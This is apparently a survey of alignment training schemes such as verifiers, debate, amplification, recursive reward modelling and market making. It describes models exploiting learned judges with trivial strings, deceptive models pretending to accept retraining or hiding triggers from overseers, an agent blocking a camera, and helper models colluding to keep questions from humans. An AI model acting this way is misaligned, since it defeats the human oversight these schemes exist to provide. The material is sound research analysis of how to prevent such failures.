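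Retraining on exploits can work well when people can identify them. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of a model's solution to each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, rejected nearly all the ten trivial responses used to test it, though none had been in its training data, and its agreement with people stayed high. But the researchers chose those ten responses in advance. They also found new exploits for GPT-4o, such as "mental process", by searching for phrases similar to known ones. A test against a model searching for weaknesses would therefore be harder.

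The closest practical example of the whole sequence is *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to predict the scores that experts gave to proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. They then trained a proof generator to maximise the verifier's score, and retrained the verifier on the new proofs as the generator improved. The verifier did not approximate HCH, because it imitated experts' scores rather than the judgement of a tree of assisted people.

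The first version of the verifier was rewarded only for getting the score right, so it could give a flawed proof the correct low score while reporting flaws that weren't there. The researchers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws were real and included the result in the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as measured by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

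To label new proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and had the checking model examine any flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or a 1 if no analysis found a genuine flaw. In the last two rounds this process replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' in quality checks. The process resembles amplification without the human, in that many slow checks produce the labels that train a faster judge. It works if different attempts make different mistakes. A verifier that misses a flaw half the time will almost certainly catch it in 64 independent attempts, but repetition doesn't help if the verifier always misses that kind of flaw.

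Human experts, not the verifier, marked the final competition proofs. With extensive search, the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. This is good evidence that a model can improve a lot by optimising against a learned judge if developers keep the judge up to date. The researchers also report that their model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but their own verifier marked those proofs, which could favour a generator trained to score well on it.

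From the second round onwards, the verifier also started from a model that had learned both to write proofs and to check them, so the judge and the optimiser were no longer separate, whereas in Hubinger's scheme they would be. Mathematics is also a favourable setting, because an expert who finds a flaw in a proof can usually show that it is real. It is less clear who could correct J's ratings of an economic policy once the arguments for it are too hard for H to check.

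### An HCH approximator as the judge of a debate

Hubinger thought that an HCH approximator could have significant advantages over a person as the judge of a debate. Training by debate already needs a model that predicts human verdicts. The HCH approximator would instead predict the verdict of HCH, which can investigate a claim in much more depth than one person.

The persuasive wrong answer c shows the benefit. Exact HCH rates it at only 3 before the debate begins, and the approximator rates it at 4. The opponent therefore only has to point to something that HCH could check, and no longer needs a short explanation that one person can follow.

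Debate might also help with d. An M trained alone on J's ratings is not rewarded for pointing out that d is meaningless, but an opponent in a debate is. If J lowers d's score from 10 to below 8.5 after reading this criticism, b wins. Kenton and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems gives some support for this. Debate kept a model from learning to impersonate its frozen judge, although that judge was an ordinary language model, not an HCH approximator.

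The protection fails if the exploit works regardless of what the opponent says. Each turn gives the debaters another chance to show J a strange string, and a string that makes J declare its author the winner could appear in a criticism as easily as in an answer. Since both debaters are copies of the same model, both would learn to use it, and the winner would depend on who used it more effectively. J would also learn from transcripts of fairly weak debaters and then have to judge much stronger ones, so it faces the same shift away from its training data as when it rates single answers. Even if J matched HCH exactly, Hubinger's objection that nobody knows what optimal play looks like would still apply.

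Saunders suggested restricting what the debaters may write. They could choose each statement from a fixed library that people had written in advance, or quote from a human-written text. A model that imitates the human judge could also reject anything unlike its training examples. He had no detailed design in mind and thought the idea might fail in some obvious way. A fixed library would exclude d, but it would also exclude b unless someone had already written it.

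## Combining imitation with a second training objective

A model can also learn from two signals in the same training run. In a scheme that Hubinger describes, M learns to copy the answers of Amp(M) and also to help Amp(M) succeed at a task. H acts in an environment that produces a reward, such as a game or a simulated business, and asks M for advice along the way. The combined loss is

L(M) = (the average, over questions q, of d(M(q), Amp(M′)(q))) − λ × (the average reward that Amp(M) earns)

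The first term is the imitation loss from before, and λ weights the reward. M′ is still a frozen copy, but developers can't freeze the M that advises H in the environment, because the reward has to improve its advice. Training treats each of M's replies to H as an action and reinforces replies that lead to high rewards.

The two signals can make up for each other's weaknesses. A reward can teach M to handle long tasks where it is hard to tell which early decision led to success, and imitation alone may not teach this. The imitation loss gives M something to learn from before it is good enough to earn any reward.

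### Annealing

Annealing a loss means gradually reducing its weight to zero during training. If developers anneal the reward, only imitation remains and the optimum is HCH. If they anneal the imitation loss, the optimum is whatever behaviour gets the most reward in the environment. Hubinger expects developers to usually want to end with imitation, because HCH is much easier to understand than the best strategy in a complicated environment.

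The block-stacking robot shows a cost of ending there. Its chance of matching its faster teacher is 0.05 × (1 − s), where s is the share of trials in which it stacks slowly, so imitation alone teaches it to drop every pile. Suppose it also earns λ for every pile it stacks. Its loss is then

−0.05 × (1 − s) − λs

The loss is lowest at s = 1, where the robot stacks every pile, until λ falls below 0.05. The minimum then moves to s = 0, and the robot goes back to dropping them. Annealing the reward therefore leads to HCH only if M can copy its overseer exactly. If developers added the reward because M couldn't do this, removing it brings back the original problem.

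Developers could instead keep the reward and use imitation as a constraint, training M to maximize reward while staying within a fixed distance of HCH. Whether this is outer aligned depends on how they measure distance and how much harm a small deviation can do. If they count changed words, for example, "the valve is safe to open" is only one word away from "the valve is not safe to open".

### Does the path matter if the end point is HCH?

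If training ends with the imitation loss alone and optimises it perfectly, the earlier reward usually makes no difference. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a reward can still help by bringing M closer to HCH than imitation alone would with the same effort. Hubinger says this requires the best behaviour in the environment to be close enough to HCH that learning one helps with the other, and he thinks success at the reward task probably has to correlate strongly with imitating HCH well. A racing game would be a poor choice because fast reactions don't help with answering questions about economic policy. He suggests language modelling or tasks where M has to win human approval, such as debate.

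If H sometimes forwards questions unchanged, HCH is not the only model with zero imitation loss, so the training path can matter even for a perfect optimiser. If M learned from the reward to give the persuasive wrong answer c to such a question, it could keep giving c after the reward is removed.

### Debate between amplified models

Hubinger had already proposed a particular reward in *Synthesizing amplification and debate*, a post from February 2020. Debate produces a reward of its own, so he suggested using it as the second objective. The debaters are copies of Amp(M) instead of copies of M, which means that a person with M's help writes each argument. Training works as follows:

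1. The system draws a question q.
2. Amp(M) writes an argument, including the answer it defends. The system records the argument and a trace of how Amp(M) produced it, so that the other side can inspect the trace for signs of deception.
3. Amp(M) judges whether the latest argument is a sufficient answer to q. If it isn't, the other side writes the next argument and this step repeats.
4. When the debate ends, Amp(M) decides which side's arguments were more helpful in answering q.
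5. M learns from three signals: a reward for the winner and a penalty for the loser, the distance between its own replies and those of Amp(M), and a penalty for catastrophic behaviour.

Developers could give the debate reward and the imitation loss fixed weights, include the imitation loss in the reward, or maximise the reward while keeping imitation above a set standard.

M can stand in for H when consulting a person isn't worthwhile. Hubinger's earlier *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (2019) gives one way to decide when to do this. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification. H splits a question into two subquestions, and a second model, the adversary, predicts how well M would answer each one. M answers the subquestion it is likely to get right, and the procedure examines the other more closely. In a tree with 1,024 questions at the bottom, a perfect adversary could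 lead the overseer to a mistake with ten choices, one at each level. But if M and the adversary both developed goals of their own, they could cooperate to keep certain questions away from H.

If every debate stops after one argument, the scheme becomes pure imitative amplification. The first side has no opponent and wins regardless of what it writes, so the reward is constant and only the imitation loss affects training. Longer debates make the scheme more like ordinary debate. Hubinger hoped that the length would adjust itself, with Amp(M) stopping early when amplification works well and continuing when it doesn't. Developers could therefore reach HCH either by annealing the reward or by making debates stop earlier and earlier.

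The stopping rule has weaknesses. A commenter pointed out that a weak Amp(M) might never stop the debate. Amp(M) could also stop too early, letting the first argument win without facing an opponent. The lightly assisted human gives c a 10, so c might end the debate before anyone can point out its flaw. Developers could withhold the reward when there is only one argument, but a side that expected to lose would still gain by ending the debate at once.

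### Shah's objection

Shah asked whether the reward was there to help models that can't imitate perfectly, and Hubinger said it was. But Shah doubted that the case for debate would carry over. That case concerns the equilibrium between two players who are both trying to win. Here, M's advice passes through people who may not behave that way, so the best advice depends on their habits.

His example is rock-paper-scissors. M advises a person who, when told to play paper, plays rock a third of the time. The equilibrium is to play each move equally often, so M has to recommend paper 50 per cent of the time, scissors 33 per cent and rock 17 per cent.

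Shah noted that this might conflict with training M to imitate Amp(M), and extending his example shows that the conflict can be severe. The person plays each move a third of the time, so the imitation loss pulls M towards recommending each move a third of the time. If M does that, the person plays rock 44 per cent of the time and paper 22 per cent, and these become M's next targets. If this process repeats, the person ends up playing rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third and paper never. An opponent who always plays paper then wins two games out of three.

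Hubinger replied that he mainly wanted the procedure to end at amplification, so he wasn't worried if the debate equilibrium shifted a little. He also expected M and Amp(M) to become nearly the same in most cases, which would restore the usual equilibrium for anyone who annealed towards debate instead. His first point is sound, because annealing away the debate reward removes the equilibrium from the final objective. His second point fails in the rock-paper-scissors example, where M and Amp(M) agree only once M has stopped recommending paper. Shah suggested that the problem might not arise with a person we trust enough to use for amplification, since Amp(M) is supposed to be more capable than M. This would require H to follow good advice reliably as well as mean well.

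### Amplification alongside reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep the reward away from M by training two models. An agent, π, learns by reinforcement learning to maximize its reward in the environment. M, which answers questions, learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to help H predict what π will do and how the environment will respond. If π plays a strategy game, for example, H might learn from M that π is about to give up a city to protect its supply line. Ideally, M's answers come to give H all the information H needs to match π's performance.

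After training, the developers discard π and use only M. They benefit from an agent trained with few restrictions on how it earns reward, but never deploy that agent.

M's loss combines imitation with prediction error:

L(M) = (imitation loss) + μ × (the error of Amp(M)'s predictions)

Here too, annealing the prediction error leaves HCH as the optimum. Hubinger points out that HCH is also the optimum without annealing if it can fully predict both π and the environment and the imitation loss keeps some weight. HCH then minimizes both losses, so M can't reduce one by increasing the other.

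If HCH can't predict π fully, M may get a lower total loss by departing from HCH. Suppose HCH has an imitation loss of 0 and a prediction error of 0.3, while another model has an imitation loss of 0.1 and a prediction error of 0.05. If the weight on prediction error, μ, is 1, the total loss is 0.3 for HCH and 0.15 for the other model. HCH has the lower total only if μ is below 0.4.

The first condition is hard to meet. With pointers, the people in HCH could predict π by running its network step by step, but Hubinger's case for the safety of HCH relies on telling them not to run such programs. So they would have to predict π by understanding it, which may be impossible if π is much better at the task than they are.

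π can still be dangerous during training, even though it is discarded at the end. A capable and deceptive π could choose its actions to influence what M learns, or escape from its environment and do harm directly. Amp(M) has to notice this in time. Learning to predict π should help, since an overseer that can predict π's next move may also see when π is about to misbehave.

### Joint or successive training

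In *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), AI forecasting and safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that both obvious ways to train a model for schemes like these are bad. Developers could train it from scratch on debates or imitation alone, but it would probably be weaker than models trained on the best available data and objectives. Or they could train the strongest model they can and then retrain it for the scheme, but the first stage might produce a model with its own goals, which could pretend to go along with the retraining.

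Christiano answered that he normally imagines training an agent and a question-answerer together, with every update affecting both, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". He thought training them one after the other would have trouble even if the model had no goals of its own. If the question-answerer learns only later, it can't use the patterns the agent picked up from its main task. Its answers will be less informed than the agent's actions, and an overseer who relies on them won't be able to define a good reward or recognise catastrophic behaviour.

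Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft, would have played as well if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano called this an empirical question with two parts. The first is whether a model only slightly larger than AlphaStar could do both, which he thought reasonably likely because it would only answer questions about things it already knew. The second is whether joint training would find that model without taking much longer, which he thought it probably would. Kokotajlo later wrote that language models trained only to predict text had mostly turned out less agent-like than he had feared. This makes retraining them less worrying, though it is weak evidence about models that have since been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

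Recent experiments on mathematics problems compare joint and successive training of a language model on two signals, a stronger model's worked solutions and a reward for correct answers. The worked solutions correspond to Amp(M)'s answers, except that they don't improve as the model does. *SRFT* (2025) added the supervised and reinforcement losses together and reported that this trained more efficiently than applying them in turn. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several similar methods and justifies them on the grounds that a separate supervised stage can introduce a bias that harms the final model.

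Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that much of the mixed methods' apparent advantage came from faulty comparisons. A bug in widely used training software discarded all but the first part of each batch during supervised training, and another bug weighted examples incorrectly. Both bugs weakened the supervised models used for comparison, but the first, in the optimiser, did not affect the mixed methods. Fixing both raised the supervised models' average score from 48.3 to 54.0. The supervised model in *SRFT*'s comparison was weak because of poorly chosen training settings, not these bugs.

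| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best published mixed method | 53.2 | 62.5 | 21.5 |

The difference was largest for Llama, a general model with little mathematical training. After the supervised stage, Llama began reinforcement learning with about 60 per cent of the possible reward, while under the mixed methods it began near zero and learned slowly. The scores for the best mixed methods come from their original papers, and Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five methods, once each. *SRFT* also kept its lead on other subjects. Still, these results are good evidence that joint training is not always better when a model has two things to learn. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*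 (2026) similarly reports that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning usually gives the best published results when developers have a reliable reward model.

Annealing towards HCH reverses that order by putting imitation last. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that performance drops substantially when supervised training comes second. Supervised training changed the model's parameters much more than reinforcement learning did, and the researchers think it overwrites what the model learned from the reward. Amplification may have less of this problem, because its imitation targets come from a person helped by the reward-trained model and so can contain some of what that model learned. These experiments didn't test such targets or gradual annealing.

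Some evidence also bears on Hubinger's condition that success at the two objectives must correlate. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models with higher scores after supervised training can end up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) cites a similar warning from Meta's technical report on Llama 4, that too much supervised training may constrain the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers therefore can't assume that progress on one objective is progress on the other, even when both concern the same mathematics problems. This work doesn't test Christiano's argument, since none of these models had to explain to an overseer what an agent knew.

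### Penalising catastrophic behaviour

All three schemes in this section include a further loss, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training. Amp(M) estimates the probability that M will do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate. In plain imitative amplification, the overseer might inspect M only when the training target changes. The further loss makes the inspection's result part of the training signal.

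Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of safety by itself. Suppose M has behaved acceptably n times, deployment is exactly like training, and every rate of bad behaviour seemed equally plausible beforehand. The probability of at least one bad action in the next m is then m/(n + m + 1). After a million good actions, this is about 0.1 per cent for the next thousand and 50 per cent for the next million. A deceptive model could also wait for something that never appears in training. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger gives Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the earlier debate example. Nobody knows those factors, so nobody can test the model on them.

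Ordinary adversarial training would need an adversary to produce the dangerous input. Christiano relaxed the requirement so that the adversary only has to describe it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He called such a description a pseudo-input. Hubinger's version of the penalty is

the highest value, over pseudo-inputs α, of P(α occurs in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given α)

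If Amp(M) estimates a 20 per cent chance that M will one day see the factors and a 50 per cent chance that M would then misbehave, the penalty is at least 0.1. Making an honest mistake or failing to do anything useful doesn't count as unacceptable.

The overseer has to be suspicious by default, since it can't rule out hidden triggers in a model it doesn't understand. M must therefore be both safe and transparent enough to convince Amp(M) that it is safe. Hubinger considers the most critical condition for the approach to be that a model this transparent can also be competitive. The inspection is also circular, because a deceptive M could mislead H during it. He suggests using a trusted earlier version of M to help search the saved versions for the point where the trouble began, then retraining from just before it. With a thousand saved versions, repeatedly halving the search range finds that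 point in about ten inspections.

The imitation loss can conflict with the penalty. HCH remains the optimum only if some perfect imitator of HCH can also convince the overseer that it is safe. To imitate a large tree of people using little compute, M has to compress what they do, and the compressed method may be hard for anyone to follow. If every accurate imitator is opaque, M can reduce the penalty only by imitating less accurately.

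The reward can have a stronger effect on M, because it trains M to change what H does, which M could do by tricking H. It can also interfere with a simpler check that Hubinger hoped to use, in which the overseer verifies only that M chooses each answer by a fixed standard and not for its later consequences. A reward that depends on many later steps pushes M towards choosing answers for those consequences. Predicting π is safer in this respect because each prediction is scored separately, though it may still be hard for M to model an agent that plans far ahead without starting to plan ahead itself. However, the reward may also teach M to explain itself clearly, since M can earn a reward through H only if H understands its advice.

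Training on the penalty pushes M away from deception from the start, whereas occasional inspections might come only after M has learned to hide. But M could also learn to look safe to the overseer without being safe. The more heavily developers train on the overseer's estimate, the weaker a low estimate is as evidence that M is safe.

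## Recursive reward modelling and market making

Unlike the combined schemes, which add a second signal to an imitation loss, recursive reward modelling does not use imitation. Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed it at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and the agent learns to maximise the modelled reward. The trained agent then helps the person evaluate the next agent, which learns a harder task.

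The reward model learns what the person wants, and the agent learns how to achieve it. The person therefore only has to evaluate results, without knowing which early decision produced them. The scheme assumes that a reward model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that evaluating a result is often easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, but holds if the person also asks for an explanation.

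Suppose developers want an agent, A₂, to write a fantasy novel. Reading and judging every draft would take far too long, so they first train a helper, A₁, to summarise plots, check grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, so a person can judge A₁'s work unaided. The person then uses A₁'s reports to judge A₂'s novels. A₂ could then help evaluate an even harder task.

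The helper's job must be simpler than the job it helps to evaluate, and the evaluation must cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a novel is original, for example, A₂ can earn full reward by copying an old one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent list what to check and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether a helper's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next agent. If developers could keep these errors within a fixed bound, they could argue by induction that every agent in the sequence is aligned.

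### The tree behind the scheme

Hubinger treats recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification in which every agent is the same model at a different time:

Mₙ₊₁ = the agent that maximises a reward model fitted to the feedback of Amp(Mₙ)

Unrolling recursive reward modelling gives the same tree as approval-based amplification, except that each link is reward modelling instead of approval maximisation. Hubinger considers it a very open question whether this tree is aligned, because each link represents a complete training process that might produce a deceptive agent.

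Unlike approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling puts a learned reward between the human and the agent. This reward can contain errors that H would not make, like the one that answer d exploits. The difference is smaller in practice, since developers who train on approval usually need a reward model too.

The number of steps matters more. Suppose H would give a quiet opening chapter a score of 5 and a sensational one a score of 8, but the quiet opening leads to a novel worth 9 and the sensational one to a novel worth 6. One-step approval teaches the agent to write the sensational opening, unless H can foresee where each one leads, while a reward for the finished novel teaches it to write the quiet one. Recursive reward modelling may therefore suit long tasks. But an agent working towards later reward can also use its early steps to influence how H judges the later ones, as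 the box-pushing agent did when it blocked the camera.

Hubinger adds that the models in the tree might compete for control of the final result if each came to value it differently. For example, suppose a plot checker scores better when plots are simple. If it cared about its score on future novels, it could write harsh reports on complicated plots so that A₂ learned to avoid them. H would then get worse novels and less honest reports.

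A reward over many steps need not cause this, because the checker could still optimise only for the current novel, but it does make the problem harder to rule out. An overseer who finds any planning ahead inside a model knows that something is wrong if reward covers a single step, but if reward covers a whole novel, the overseer has to work out whether the planning extends beyond that novel. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) describes this limit as considerably harder to enforce.

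Recursive reward modelling also resembles debate when the helper, A₁, is trained to criticise. H can use A₁'s criticism to judge A₂'s plan, and can train A₁ by judging the criticism itself. Unlike two opposing debaters, A₁ and A₂ can both be rewarded, because H can reward A₁ for honestly reporting that the plan has no serious flaw.

### Summarising books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested the pattern on whole novels. A fixed program cut each book into passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary was left. Each level made the text five to ten times shorter. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level as context for the story so far.

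People trained the model by writing summaries for it to copy and by choosing the better of two summaries it had written. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to maximise the reward. At the higher levels, people worked from the model's own lower-level summaries instead of the book. Otherwise, each example would have required someone to read an entire book, at more than 50 times the cost.

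The experiment is useful here because it compares copying with reinforcement learning while the way of splitting the task stays the same. For this comparison, the researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise passages near the start of books:

| Human data for reinforcement learning | Human data for copying alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 choices | 10,000 written summaries | About equal |
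| 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 choices | 20,000 written summaries | Reinforcement learning clearly better |

People also chose between summaries three times as fast as they wrote them. Copying is therefore a good way to start, but after several thousand examples people's time is better spent judging summaries than writing them. The comparison covers only the lowest level, where people judged summaries of the original text, so it doesn't show whether judging keeps this advantage when people have to rely on a model's summaries.

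For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15 per cent scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, and they often read like lists of events.

Errors built up between levels. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only this passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. People judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, so someone judging the next level up would have accepted a summary that repeated the mistake. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any single level. Training on the full tree also did no better than training on its first branch, and the last full-tree model was noticeably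 worse than the one before it.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a version of both iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. But they rewarded each summary separately and passed no reward between levels. The experiment therefore tests a learned reward and help from a model, but not the long-term rewards that distinguish recursive reward modelling from approval-based amplification. They also did not train a model to summarise a book in one step, as full distillation would require.

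Shao and colleagues' 2025 proof system, which uses a flaw checker, and Kenton and colleagues' 2026 debate experiment, which uses a critic, follow the same pattern with a model in place of the human. Both results support the idea that a helper with a narrower job can keep a reward useful for longer. Neither covers tasks like writing a novel, where it is much harder to establish that a reported flaw is real.

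### One round of market making

In recursive reward modelling, H still judges what the agent produces, whereas in market making H only states a belief. One model, M, predicts what H will believe about a question after reading a series of arguments. A second model, Adv, writes the arguments and is rewarded for changing M's prediction. After training, developers keep M and discard Adv. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) classes market making as a variant of debate, which fairly describes Adv's role. M's role is closer to imitation, since M learns to give the same belief that H states.

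For a yes-or-no question, let pₜ be M's prediction at step t and p\* the probability that H gives at the end. A simple version uses

M's loss at step t = −p\* ln pₜ − (1 − p\*) ln(1 − pₜ)

Adv's reward at step t = |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|

Suppose the question is whether answer c, the persuasive wrong one, is correct. An early training round might go like this:

| Latest argument from Adv | M's prediction | Adv's reward | M's loss |
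|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 | – | 1.12 |
| c misquotes a figure | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| A second edition of the source has the figure c gives | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| The publisher withdrew the second edition's figure | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| c contains a spelling mistake | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 |

M's prediction has stopped changing, so the round ends. H reads all four arguments and gives c a probability of 0.10 of being correct. M's opening prediction of 0.70, made before any arguments, has the highest loss, so training moves M's opening predictions on similar questions closer to 0.10.

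M predicts H's final belief, not H's current one. Once M has learned to anticipate the rebuttal, an argument that would convince H only briefly no longer changes M's prediction, so Adv gets no reward for it.

In the example, Adv earned a total of 0.90 although the prediction fell by only 0.60 overall. An Adv that planned ahead could therefore gain by withholding facts and moving M's prediction back and forth. Hubinger wants Adv to consider only the next change in the prediction, so that its best strategy is to present at once everything that pushes the prediction in one direction. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar for information that changes your mind, and Christiano rejected the idea because the liar could sell the information in tiny pieces.

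### What a stable prediction means

The name comes from an analogy with a prediction market, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a trader can raise the event's probability to 60 per cent. By buying "yes" shares first, the trader makes an average profit of 50 per cent. If the trader can instead lower the probability to 20 per cent, "no" shares that cost 60 cents become worth 80 cents on average, for a profit of 33 per cent. If the price has settled and no trader can profit this way, the price already reflects everything that traders could do to the event.

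In market making, the event being predicted is H's final belief, and the traders' actions are arguments. If M's prediction settles at 0.10, M estimates that H would assign a probability of 0.10 after hearing every argument Adv could give. *AI safety via market making* compares this with debate, where the judge hears only the best cases for two positions. Market making should account for every position that H might find convincing.

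This stability doesn't guarantee that H's beliefs are true. Hubinger accepts that a bad argument may convince people more than any good one, even after they have heard every counterargument. If the flaw in c is too complicated for H to follow, M's prediction can settle at 0.90.

M's prediction can also stop changing because H has stopped reading. One commenter on the proposal imagined a first argument that persuades H and also convinces H not to read the rest. Nothing Adv writes afterwards can affect H, so M's prediction stays constant and looks the same as a considered judgement.

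M's own answers can create another false stability. Hubinger lets Adv cite M's answers to other questions, so a claim about a long sum can rest on M's totals for its two halves. A commenter pointed out that two wrong answers could then support each other. For example, Adv could defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing M's answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and defend that answer by citing the first. H can easily check such a small sum, but might not notice the circle in a long calculation. HCH has the same weakness when people don't ask simpler subquestions. The remedy is also the same, which is for H to accept only arguments that rest on simpler questions. This is easy in arithmetic but much harder in ethics or politics, where it is often unclear which question is simpler.

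Some questions may take too long to settle. Another commenter asked what M would do if someone in 1690 wanted to know whether liberal democracy was a good idea, since people have argued about it for centuries without agreeing. If every training round stops after a fixed number of arguments, M learns to predict what H thinks at that point. Hubinger would continue each round until M's prediction stops changing, but couldn't say how M would handle a question that needs far more arguments than any in training.

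Training may also have no stable point to reach. Suppose M has to predict how many coins, out of a large number, H will say landed heads, and H can check only one coin at a time. If Adv always revealed every coin, M would learn to give the right total from the start, and Adv would earn no reward. If Adv sometimes revealed one coin at random, M would stay uncertain and Adv would keep earning reward. Hubinger replied that this Adv takes into account how its own behaviour shaped M's training, whereas he wants one that treats M as fixed. The commenter doubted that the proposed training would produce such an Adv.

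### Rewarding information in hindsight

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, extend market making beyond predictions. Copies of a model take turns giving H information that might help with a decision. When no copy has anything worthwhile to add, H, now with all the information, rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision H would have made at that point.

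They illustrate the problem with an event that H thinks has a 10 per cent chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40 per cent, and missing context then lowers it to 20. If H used a logarithmic score and judged information immediately, the claim alone would seem worth 0.31 points, but the claim with its context would seem worth only 0.04. A model trained on immediate judgements would leave out the context.

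Judging moves in hindsight changes the rewards. If the first copy gives only the claim, H's belief moves from 10 to 40 per cent. A second copy can then earn 0.09 points by supplying the context, which lowers H's belief to 20 per cent. The first copy's move now looks like a mistake, and it loses 0.05 points. It does better by giving the claim and the context together, which still earns 0.04 points.

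Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that, at equilibrium, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably challenge, and the later copies stay silent. If several pieces of information meet this condition, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to H when seen alone. The silence corresponds to a stable prediction, but they show that H can still be wrong.

In their example, H prefers option 0, although option 1 is better. One fact favours option 1 and another seems to refute it, and both cost little to produce. A third fact shows that the refutation fails, but producing it costs 100, far more than the right decision is worth. The first copy therefore never mentions the first fact, and H stays with option 0. They hope to prove that the cost of defending the truth limits how bad the outcome can be. Obfuscated arguments create a similar problem in debate.

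### Tests with prompted models

Experiments so far provide little evidence about these equilibria. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, Holmes showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but did not implement the training steps. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, also used prompts instead of training. One copy of a model judged a claim and gave a probability, another copy argued for a change, and the first copy then revised its judgement. The exchange stopped after ten judgements, or when the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

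On five sets of questions with known answers, the models' settled judgements were often more accurate than their first ones, but not reliably so. Qwen models improved by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the set. GPT models ranged from 1 point worse to about 3 points better, and one of them, gpt-oss-20b, did worse on four of the five sets.

The stopping rule was also loose. Judgements of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60 would count as stable even though the model had changed its answer from no to yes. More importantly, the first copy was revising its own opinion rather than predicting a person's. There was also no Adv trained to change that opinion, so the experiment is better evidence about whether models benefit from reconsidering than about whether market making leads to the truth.

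### The choices that generate the schemes

The schemes described differ mainly in what the model learns from, who oversees it, whether training updates the overseer's help, and how many steps a reward covers. Changing one or two of these choices turns one scheme into another. For example, approval-based amplification becomes recursive reward modelling if developers put a learned reward between H and the agent and let it cover many steps. Developers can also combine schemes. Hubinger suggested looking for a way to combine market making with his earlier proposal for debate between amplified models.

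In the table, "help" means whatever models assist the overseer, including debaters and models that write arguments.

| Scheme | What the model learns from | Overseer | Does training update the help? | Steps a reward covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | The overseer's answers | H with a copy of M | Yes | No reward |
| Approval-based amplification | The overseer's ratings | H with a copy of M | Yes | One |
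| Debate | The judge's verdicts | H, who hears both debaters | Yes | One debate |
| Imitating HCH, then optimising for its approval | The approximator's ratings | HCH approximator | No, unless developers retrain the approximator | One |
| Debate before an HCH approximator | The approximator's verdicts | HCH approximator, which reads both debaters | Yes, but the approximator stays fixed | One debate |
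| Imitation with an added reward | The overseer's answers and H's success at a task | H with M, plus the environment | Yes | Many |
| Debate between amplified models | The overseer's answers and verdicts | H with M | Yes | One debate |
| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | The overseer's answers and H's prediction errors | H with M | Yes | One for M, many for the separate agent |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward fitted to H's feedback | H with the previous agent | Yes | Many |
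| Book summaries | People's summaries, then a reward fitted to their choices | People who read the model's lower-level summaries | Yes | One |
| Market making | H's final belief for M, changes in M's prediction for Adv | H, who reads Adv's arguments | Yes | One |

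## What each scheme could solve at its optimum

Irving and colleagues proposed a way to compare how far schemes like these could extend a person's abilities. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm of limited power, assumed both debaters play perfectly, and asked which problems the debate would settle correctly. Hubinger applied the same method to other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*.

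Complexity theory sorts problems with yes-or-no answers into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The table lists the six relevant classes, and each contains all the ones above it.

| Class | Problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
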